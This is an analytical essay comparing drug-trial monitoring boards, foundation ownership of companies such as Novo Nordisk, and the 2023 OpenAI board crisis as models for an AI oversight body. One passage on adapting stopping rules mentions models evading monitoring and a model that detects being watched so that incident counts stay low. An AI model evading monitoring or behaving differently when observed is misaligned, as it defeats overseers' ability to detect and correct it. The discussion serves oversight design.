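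The trial is good evidence that advisers without a veto can change what happens when they arrive early and talk directly to everyone involved. It is much weaker evidence that they judge well, because the researchers measured how long treatment went on and had no independent way to tell whether a consultant was right about a particular case. Howard Brody, who directed a medical humanities institute in Texas, remarked that ethics committees would not be approved if they were a drug, according to Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation*.

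### How a data monitoring board stops a trial

Data monitoring boards are the closest medical precedent for outsiders who understand the evidence and can get something dangerous stopped. In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly give some patients the new drug and others a placebo or an older treatment. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. This "blinding" keeps people's expectations from affecting the results, but it also makes it hard for the doctors running the trial to tell whether the drug is harming patients.

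The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public agency, therefore appoints a separate board that can see unblinded interim data, meaning the results so far for each treatment group. An independent statistician prepares the tables so that the board doesn't have to rely on the people whose work it is checking. Members discuss the results privately, then recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but if it rejected the recommendation, it would have to explain why it had ignored specialists who had seen the evidence.

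A trial of the heart drug anacetrapib shows how to separate these roles. *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)* lists five voting members on the monitoring committee and a nonvoting statistician who was not the trial's own. The drug company Merck had four nonvoting representatives on the steering committee, which ran the trial, and none on the monitoring committee.

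Boards also need a rule for when to stop a trial, because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a drug has no effect. If researchers test the results once, using the usual 5% standard, they have a 5% chance of finding a difference that is only luck. If they test five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as one result meets that standard, the chance rises to about 14%.

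Statisticians solve this by demanding much stronger evidence early in the trial. A common method, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, uses the statistic *z*, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). The board recommends stopping at look *k* of *K* if *z*, in either direction, exceeds:

limit at look *k* = *C* × √(*K*/*k*)

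The constant *C* keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. For five looks it is about 2.04, which gives these limits:

| Look | Share of the data collected | Limit for *z* | Chance of a difference this large if the drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

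Boards often accept weaker evidence when the difference points to harm. They also treat the limits as guidance, because members may learn something the rule's writers didn't expect. But setting the limits in advance makes it harder for either side to adjust the standard to fit the results.

### The hormone therapy trial

In the 1990s, researchers hoped that taking hormones after menopause would protect women from heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, tested this by giving 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Its protocol named coronary heart disease as the main outcome for judging benefit and breast cancer as the main outcome for judging harm, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*. The researchers also used a global index that combined the most important benefits and risks.

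The monitoring board let the trial continue after the first bad sign. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, a report on a similar trial in Estonia, explains that in 2000 and 2001 the board recommended that researchers tell the women that the hormones probably would not protect their hearts. The trial continued because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. By July 2002, the breast cancer results had passed the limit set in advance, and the global index showed more harm than benefit. The researchers had planned for the trial to last 8.5 years. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that they stopped it on the board's recommendation after an average of 5.6 years.

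Two related trials show that the funder makes the final decision. The US National Institutes of Health ended a companion trial of oestrogen alone because the treatment increased strokes and did not protect the heart. *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* describes how the Medical Research Council closed that British hormone trial in October 2002, although its data monitoring committee had supported continuing. A funder can therefore be either more or less cautious than its board.

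The board had good reason to stop the American trial to protect the women in it, but its decision couldn't establish what doctors should do for everyone else. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, the added risk for each woman was small, and most participants had started taking hormones long after menopause. Later analyses suggested that the risks might differ for younger women.

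### The dispute over Vioxx

The board for a trial called VIGOR faced a harder case and handled it less convincingly. Merck wanted to show that its new painkiller, Vioxx, did less damage to the stomach and gut than an older one, naproxen, so it tested both in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious gut injuries, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* reports that 0.5% of the patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so its results alone couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

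The board saw the gap between the groups widen during the trial. At its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006), a blog post, summarises the US broadcaster NPR's 2006 investigation of this decision. Several medical experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the rising number of heart problems should have ended the trial early. The board replied that it had been unable to tell whether Vioxx or naproxen explained the difference. Curt Furberg, one of NPR's experts, objected that there was no evidence that naproxen protected the heart.

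NPR also reported that the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the position. After the board's final meeting, while some patients were still taking their drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Weinblatt said that he had always used his independent medical judgement and that the contract created no conflict because the board had completed its task. A second member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he hadn't spoken for Merck while on the board, but later found records of presentations he had given for the company in 1999.

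The board's working arrangements were also poor. A Merck employee attended all its meetings, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said her presence had not stifled the discussion. When the board asked for an analysis of the heart problems, Merck wanted to wait. Weinblatt insisted, but then accepted Merck's proposal to count only the problems reported up to one month before the trial ended. As a result, the published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

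None of this proves that money influenced the board's decision. Weinblatt pressed Merck for the analysis when the company wanted to delay, and members with no financial ties would also have lacked a placebo group for comparison. But because of the ties, no one could fully trust the decision afterwards. The cutoff date may have mattered more than the shares, because it let the sponsor decide, after the board was already worried, which evidence would count. A board with its own statistician and a written right to the complete data would have been in a much stronger position.

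Merck added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to Vioxx's label in 2002 and withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found an increased risk compared with a placebo. More than 80 million people had taken it by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The estimate is rough, because it applies the risk from one trial to everyone who took the drug, however briefly. A review that Merck's board commissioned for about $21 million concluded that management had "acted with integrity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

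### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A data monitoring board decides whether a drug trial on consenting volunteers should continue, and regulators decide later whether the company may sell the drug. A guardian body that reviews a model's release has to consider people who never agreed to take part, and often no regulator reviews the release separately afterward.

The board also counts a harm that was defined in advance and can be confirmed. Doctors can diagnose breast cancer, and the hormone trial's protocol had named it as the main harm before the first woman took a pill. AI companies' capability thresholds, which resemble stopping rules, measure what a model can do in a test, while the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, no one could convert that score into an expected number of attacks or injuries.

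In a drug trial, the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the drug. No comparable group exists for a widely used AI model. If cyberattacks increased after a release, the cause might be the new model, a competitor's model or something unrelated to AI. A company could give a new feature to a random half of its customers, but this would reveal little about cyberattacks, because the victims would usually be other people. The argument over naproxen shows that a poor comparison can cause serious problems even for specialists examining real heart attacks.

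Trial boards can also wait while evidence accumulates. The Women's Health Initiative board watched for years as the difference in cases between the two groups grew. A guardian body can't do that with the disasters it most wants to prevent, because the first one might kill thousands. A run of safe releases is weak evidence that such disasters are unlikely. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 per release, a body would need to see about 3,000 releases without one, assuming every release carried the same risk.

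Smaller failures do accumulate, so a guardian body could use the trial board's methods for them. Before a limited release, it could set a maximum number of confirmed cases in which users got past the safeguards or the model evaded monitoring. An analyst who didn't report to management could count the cases, and the company could agree to pause if the number passed the limit. This would work best for common kinds of misuse and less well for a model that can tell when it is being watched, because the count might stay low while the danger grew.

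## How well do charitable foundations govern the companies they own?

Unlike data monitoring boards, which disband when their trials end, some charitable foundations have controlled large companies for generations, under board members who have no share in the profits. Most are in northern Europe, where they control the brewer Carlsberg, the German engineering company Bosch and the drug company Novo Nordisk. In Denmark, they control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, according to Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018, published in a law journal in 2021). The companies publish accounts every year, so researchers can check their performance much more easily than a hospital committee's.

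### How a foundation controls a company

A foundation of this kind usually begins when a founder, late in life, gives it a controlling stake in the company. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The foundation has no owners, and a board runs it according to the founder's charter. The board usually fills its own vacancies, but the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882.

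The foundation's board seldom manages the business directly. Like Anthropic's trustees, it influences the business by electing the company's directors. It elects them by voting the foundation's shares at the general meeting.

A foundation can keep control while owning only a minority of the company if its shares carry extra votes. At Novo Nordisk, each A share carries ten votes and each B share carries one. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through its investment company, Novo Holdings. According to Novo Nordisk's *Notice convening Extraordinary General Meeting* (2025), the A shares make up 107.5 million Danish kroner (DKK) of the company's nominal capital and the B shares make up DKK 339.0 million. The A shares' part of the vote is therefore:

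(10 × 107.5) / (10 × 107.5 + 339.0) = 76%

The foundation also owns some B shares. Novo Nordisk's *Value creation*, part of its annual report, gives the foundation's total as 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, which implies this split:

| Shares | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's A shares | 24.1% | 76.0% |
| The foundation's B shares | 4.0% | 1.3% |
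| All other B shares | 71.9% | 22.7% |

Other investors thus own almost three-quarters of the company but can't outvote the foundation even if they all agree. They also can't buy the foundation out. Its articles forbid it to sell the A shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

### A rich foundation and modestly paid directors

Novo Nordisk pays dividends in proportion to capital, so the foundation receives 28.1% of them. In 2025, that was about DKK 14.6 billion of the nearly DKK 52 billion paid to shareholders. The foundation therefore has a large financial stake in the company.

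Directors of Danish industrial foundations have little personal financial stake in the companies their foundations own. Hansmann and Thomsen found that these directors earned an average of about $13,600 a year, compared with $42,200 for directors of listed companies without a foundation owner. One in ten received nothing. Their pay is fixed, with no share options, and they seldom if ever own part of the company. They also have little reason to impress a future employer, because their average age is 64.

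But like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they have a reason to want high profits, because most charters tell them to give surplus money to good causes. Most also tell the board to look after the company. The Hempel Foundation, which owns the Danish company Hempel, must first secure the business "on a sound business and economic basis" and then support charity. A director who follows that charter rarely has to choose between the mission and the company's success, whereas a guardian body at an AI company might have to.

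Hardly anyone can remove these directors. The Danish regulator checks that a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but it can't intervene in business decisions, and it can replace board members only for gross violations. Members of the public generally can't sue directors for bad management. Economists would ordinarily expect companies governed this way to do badly, since nobody in charge gains from efficiency or loses a job for tolerating waste.

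### How the companies perform

The Danish foundation-owned companies have been about as profitable as others. Between 1982 and 1992, they earned an average return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) of 11.4%, compared with 11.3% for family-owned companies and 10.9% for companies with many small investors. They were ahead from 1995 to 2002, at 14.5%, and slightly behind from 2003 to 2008, at 11.1% against 12.7% for listed companies generally. None of these differences was statistically significant.

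The comparison may make the foundations look better than they are. Foreign buyers often purchase the most profitable investor-owned companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the figures. Foundations generally refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in. Smaller foundation-owned companies have tended to do worse than their competitors, while larger ones have tended to do better.

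Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, matched foundation-owned companies from around the world with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry. The final sample covered 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the others on both profits and stock market valuation. They also made better acquisitions, which is surprising, because managers who face little pressure from shareholders might be expected to overpay for other companies in order to run a bigger business.

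Foundations also seem to be patient owners. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less, and tended to survive longer. Keeping managers longer could mean a foundation supports good managers through a bad year, or that it is slow to dismiss poor ones.

The researchers have a stake of their own. Several industrial foundations have funded Schröder and Thomsen, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation endows Thomsen's professorship, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Center for Enterprise Foundations*. The 2018 study did not disclose that nine foundations had helped pay for the wider research project behind it, and Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added this in a *Corrigendum*. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and earlier studies in Germany and Sweden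 had similar results, but independent researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on it heavily.

### Does distance from management help?

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundations do better than others. They studied 110 nonfinancial Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, all above a modest size and with a foundation holding more than half the votes.

They gave each foundation one point for each of six features:

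- no more than two of its board members also sit on the company's board
- private investors own some of the company
- some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange
- the foundation owns more than one company
- the foundation has a different address from the company
- its charter contains a general charitable purpose

The second and third features exclude each other, so the highest possible score is five. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, called this combination "managerial distance". Hansmann and Thomsen expected a distant board to see the company more as an outside owner would and less as its managers do.

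Companies with a score of zero had an average return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of total assets) of 3.3%, compared with 12.6% for those with a score of five. Some of that gap reflects other differences, such as size and industry. After Hansmann and Thomsen adjusted for these, each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. A five-point difference would then correspond to about 5.5 percentage points, which is still large compared with the average return of 5%.

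Profits had a less simple relationship with the proportion of the foundation's board members who were also directors or executives of the company, as the table shows.

| Company insiders on the foundation's board | Part of the sample | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25–50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50–75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75–99% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

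Boards with one or two insiders among about six members had the best results. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such a board is independent but still knows what is happening in the company. Boards with no insiders did as badly as those made up entirely of insiders, but the group with no insiders included only about eight companies, so this is weak evidence against a guardian body that excludes everyone from the company.

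Distance also seems to affect whether chief executives keep their jobs. Each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a new chief executive in a given year by about 1.6, and the effect appeared stronger when profits were low. The data don't distinguish dismissals from retirements, though.

Another result is relevant to whether a guardian body should hire its own staff. About a third of the foundations had their own chief executive, and those foundations' companies earned 2.8 percentage points less than the rest, other things being equal. Hansmann and Thomsen had thought this person might make the board more independent. They suspect that someone who deals with the company full-time may instead grow attached to it and persuade the board to feel the same way.

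### Why the link doesn't prove a cause

A profitable company can more easily list its shares, buy other companies or pay for a separate office, so its foundation could score highly because the company had already done well. To check this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated the scores for 1998. These predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 didn't predict higher scores later. This makes it less likely that profits produced the scores, although a single year's profits are a poor measure of a company's performance.

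Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, which is the usual way to get closer to a cause. The link almost disappeared, but the foundations' scores changed so little that the result is weak evidence for or against a causal effect.

A third factor could also explain both the scores and the profits. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that the foundations' structures arose largely by accident, from things like the founder's family and social circle. But the data can't rule out that a founder with a wide circle of able friends built a stronger company and also had more outsiders to put on the foundation's board.

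Some of the six features also don't seem to work everywhere. In the Danish sample, listed companies earned a 10.6% return on assets, compared with 4.2% for unlisted ones. But in their international study, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable when they were unlisted. It is plausible that a board should keep some distance from management, but the evidence is too mixed to treat the six features as a recipe.

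### The 2025 dispute at Novo Nordisk

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board. The company had grown enormously by selling diabetes and weight-loss drugs, but its share price had been falling since mid-2024. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, approached the company's chair, Helge Lund. The foundation wanted more board seats and a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*.

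On 16 May, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen would step down as chief executive by "mutual agreement" with the board. Sørensen joined the board as an observer. The company later chose Mike Doustdar to succeed Jørgensen, and in September Doustdar announced plans to reorganise the business. The foundation supported the appointment and the plans.

The two boards then disagreed about who should oversee Doustdar. The company's directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted much more extensive changes. In Novo Nordisk's announcement of 21 October 2025, Lund said that the two sides had been unable to reach "a common understanding". Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the directors called a special shareholders' meeting instead of continuing the argument. Lund and six others on the 12-member board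 said they would not stand for election.

The same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed Sørensen as the company's new chair for two to three years. He would support the new management and find a long-term successor. On 14 November, the shareholders elected him and three others. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors now counted as independent, although Novo Nordisk planned to restore an independent majority in March 2026.

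Sørensen's knowledge came largely from running Novo Nordisk as chief executive from 2000 to 2016, before Jørgensen succeeded him. When he joined the board as an observer, he called Novo Nordisk "a great company that I obviously know very well". An outsider could have seen the share price falling, but would have found it harder to judge whether the chief executive or the whole board needed replacing.

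Sørensen was free to act on what he knew because neither the company's managers nor its other shareholders could remove him from his position at the foundation. The company classified him as "not independent" because he chaired the foundation, its controlling owner, but a guardian body is supposed to have that connection. His 16 years in charge of the company are a more serious concern, because a former chief executive may be attached to his old strategy or to people he promoted. Personal loyalty didn't stop Sørensen, who was evidently willing to see his own successor replaced, but the new directors may find it harder to challenge him.

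It's too soon to say that the foundation was right. The seven directors who left had overseen what Sørensen himself called "years of unprecedented growth", and continuity might have served the company better. Sørensen's experience also had gaps, and the foundation wanted the new board to include people who knew the American drug market and direct marketing to consumers. A former AI executive who had been away for nine years would have much larger gaps.

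Depending on former insiders can also leave very few people to choose from. In October, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post* (Jæger, 2026) reported that Jørgensen would become chair of Lundbeck, another Danish drug company. A month later, *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (B.T., 2026) reported that Karsten Munk Knudsen, Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, would run the Lundbeck Foundation, which owns a large part of Lundbeck. Knudsen will therefore help oversee a company whose chair used to be his boss. Both men know the drug business well, but Knudsen may be slow to conclude that Jørgensen is doing a bad job.

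### The attempted sale of Hershey

The Milton Hershey School Trust has controlled the American chocolate company Hershey for about a century and supports a school for children in need. In 2002, its trustees planned to sell the company to make the school less dependent on one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, arguing that a sale would harm the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan.

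Hershey's share price rose when investors heard about the plan and fell when the trustees abandoned it. In a 2008 study of these movements, Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick concluded that the trust's control was making the company less efficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was a single incident. Over the four years around it, Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the wider stock market, as they had over several decades.

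Both findings could be correct. A buyer might pay extra for a company that is doing well, perhaps to combine their sales networks, so a jump in the share price doesn't show that the trustees had governed badly. The dispute was mostly about whose interests should come first, which neither expertise in chocolate nor the trustees' lack of a personal stake would have settled. Selling might have given the school a safer income, while keeping the company might have protected local jobs.

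### The banks that failed

The worst failures under Danish foundations happened in banking. A 1988 law let savings associations become companies controlled by new foundations. Seventeen did, and only six survived to 2009. Some collapsed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and Hansmann and Thomsen report that the foundations' directors were partly blamed for monitoring them poorly.

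The law had made monitoring difficult. It required each bank's board to fill most of the foundation's board with its own members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Parliament reversed the rule in 2011. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest another explanation, which is that these banks had no admired founder whose work the directors felt a duty to continue.

But overlapping boards can't be the whole explanation. In the industrial sample, 39% of the foundations had boards made up entirely of company insiders, and their companies still earned about 4% on their assets. The type of business may explain the difference. When a brewery makes a mistake, its sales usually fall and the foundation can replace the managers. A bank can report good profits for years while making loans that will all fail in the same downturn, and by the time the foundation sees the losses, it may be too late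 to save the bank.

The foundations' record is a fairly good reason to trust people without a personal stake to choose a company's directors and judge its strategy, but a much weaker reason to trust them to recognise a dangerous product while the profits still look good. A dangerous AI model could earn a lot of money before it caused a disaster. The foundation at Novo Nordisk had about a year of falling share prices as a warning, and if its new chair does badly, it can replace him too. Regulators also decide for it whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Both of the main studies of profits left out financial companies, where directors most need to judge rare and severe losses.

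## Why was the OpenAI board's 2023 decision reversed?

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days it had agreed to take him back. By contrast, when the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the drug company's directors in 2025, the change held. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman had no shares in the company. The board acted because it had concluded that it couldn't trust him, not because it was deciding whether to release a model. The case is therefore better evidence about a guardian body's information and power than about its ability to judge technical risk.

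### The six directors

In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit with a six-member board, and it controlled a for-profit company. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, had stakes in the company but no vote on the nonprofit's board.

| Director | Main job | Stake in OpenAI | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Indirect only | Lost his job and board seat |
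| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Shares | Lost his board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Shares | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | None | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None | Voted for it |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director of a policy research centre at Georgetown University | None | Voted for it |

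OpenAI said at the time that its independent directors held no equity. Altman's interest came through Y Combinator, a startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Brockman's shares were worth nearly $30 billion by 2026, as Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had shares but, on his lawyer's instructions, wouldn't say what they were worth.

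OpenAI's bylaws clearly allowed a majority of the board to remove any director by written consent, without a warning or a formal meeting. But the board had six members, so the three outsiders needed the vote of at least one company insider to reach a majority. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. It hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left in 2023 and most of those who remained were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

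### From the dismissal to Altman's return

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman with only minutes' warning. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made it harder for them to do their job (Fortune, 2023). They gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest, and several senior researchers also left. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion earlier that year, received little notice.

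OpenAI's executives then told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he didn't think these were such circumstances. Toner's answer is a defensible reading of the mission, which was supposed to come before the company's survival. But it can't have reassured employees who were worried about losing their jobs.

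Murati soon wanted to rehire Altman. Two technology executives reportedly turned down the chief executive job. On Sunday, the board gave it to Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became the third person to hold it in three days. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

On Monday, more than 500 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI and that they would leave for its new subsidiary unless the directors resigned, according to Fortune (2023). They also accused the directors of providing no evidence against Altman. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

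The employees also had money at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, and the crisis threatened the sale. Thrive reportedly planned to go ahead with it once Altman was back.

The two sides reached an agreement on the night of 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer seat. The old directors also won concessions. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, and he and Brockman didn't regain their board seats, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

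### How the board learned about ChatGPT

Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Toner testified by video that she had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company was doing. She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee him.

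Toner had already told this story in 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said then that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become as popular as it did, so managers' failure to tell the board about it beforehand may have been less deliberate than it now looks. Still, the board's technical competence made no difference to the release, because directors who don't know that a product is coming can't ask to see its safety tests or request a delay.

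McCauley also testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, but the directors came to doubt what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. She said her concerns included complaints from senior executives, Altman's resistance to oversight and his lies.

### Sutskever's memo

The directors' most detailed evidence came from inside the company. Sutskever told the three outside directors about his concerns in 2023, and one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman, and he also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

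Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Toner testified that material from Murati and Sutskever had significantly strengthened the board's existing concerns, according to The Verge (2026). But Sutskever had checked very little of the material. One claim in the memo, about Altman's earlier career, came from Brad Lightcap, another executive, who had told Murati, who told Sutskever. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it. He also named several people the directors might want to interview, but didn't speak to them himself. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him, because he fully believed Murati.

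Sutskever didn't know whether the outside directors had followed up his suggestions, and he recalled no discussion of it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. He is one of the world's best-known AI researchers, but his technical expertise didn't help him here because the task was closer to an employment investigation. An experienced human resources lawyer would probably have handled it better.

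### The GPT-4 Turbo review

One allegation in the memo concerned a safety review. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel, reviewed new models before release. In 2023, the company was preparing to launch GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of its best model. Accounts of what happened differ in an important way.

| Person | Account | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman falsely told her that the legal department had said the model didn't need a review; she made sure it had one | Spoke to Altman and to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer |
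| Sutskever | Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion | Heard it from Murati |
| McCauley | Altman was dishonest about the launch and wrongly described the legal department's position | Was a director at the time |
| Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer | Altman released the model without a review and falsely said that none was necessary | Asked an expert witness to assume it |

Murati's testimony, which Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, is the most useful because she had spoken to both men. She said their accounts didn't match, so she sent the model to the safety board as a precaution. If she is right, Molo's version is wrong about the most serious point. Sutskever, who had written about the dispute in his memo, testified that he didn't know whether the review had happened or whether Altman had opposed it, although he had thought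 he knew at the time.

Press reports sometimes confuse this dispute with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine. The two involved different models, and evidence about one doesn't settle what happened with the other.

The expert witness was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. He testified that if the facts Molo described were true, a board couldn't accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe. A lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need that knowledge to assess a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

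He was right about that part of the job, because anyone could find out whether Altman had misreported Kwon's advice by talking to both men and reading their messages. Judging the quality of the review would have been much harder. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, meaning that there was no clear-cut way to test their safety, and said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Nobody asked the directors to repeat or overrule the safety board's assessment of GPT-4 Turbo, so their reaction to the dispute can't show whether they would have understood the test results.

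### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, telling the court that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). When a reporter asked why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors.

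The findings of the investigation Altman had accepted partly favour each side. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old directors had described their reasons accurately in public and had acted within their broad discretion. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. But it also found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

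This last finding does not show that the dismissal was unjustified, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when nothing obliges it to. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Taylor also said the old board had acted in good faith.

The review warrants caution. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have stayed out would have been awkward for them. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But OpenAI didn't publish WilmerHale's full findings, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

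The finding about safety doesn't contradict the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. Toner said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he said about a safety review, without believing the model was dangerous.

The trial didn't settle whose account was right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge said substantial evidence supported their finding, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

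Several witnesses also had their own interests. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Sutskever founded another, still has a financial interest in OpenAI, and believed that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. His testimony about the memo's weaknesses helped OpenAI, but it is more believable because it also made him look careless.

### Did the directors misjudge Altman?

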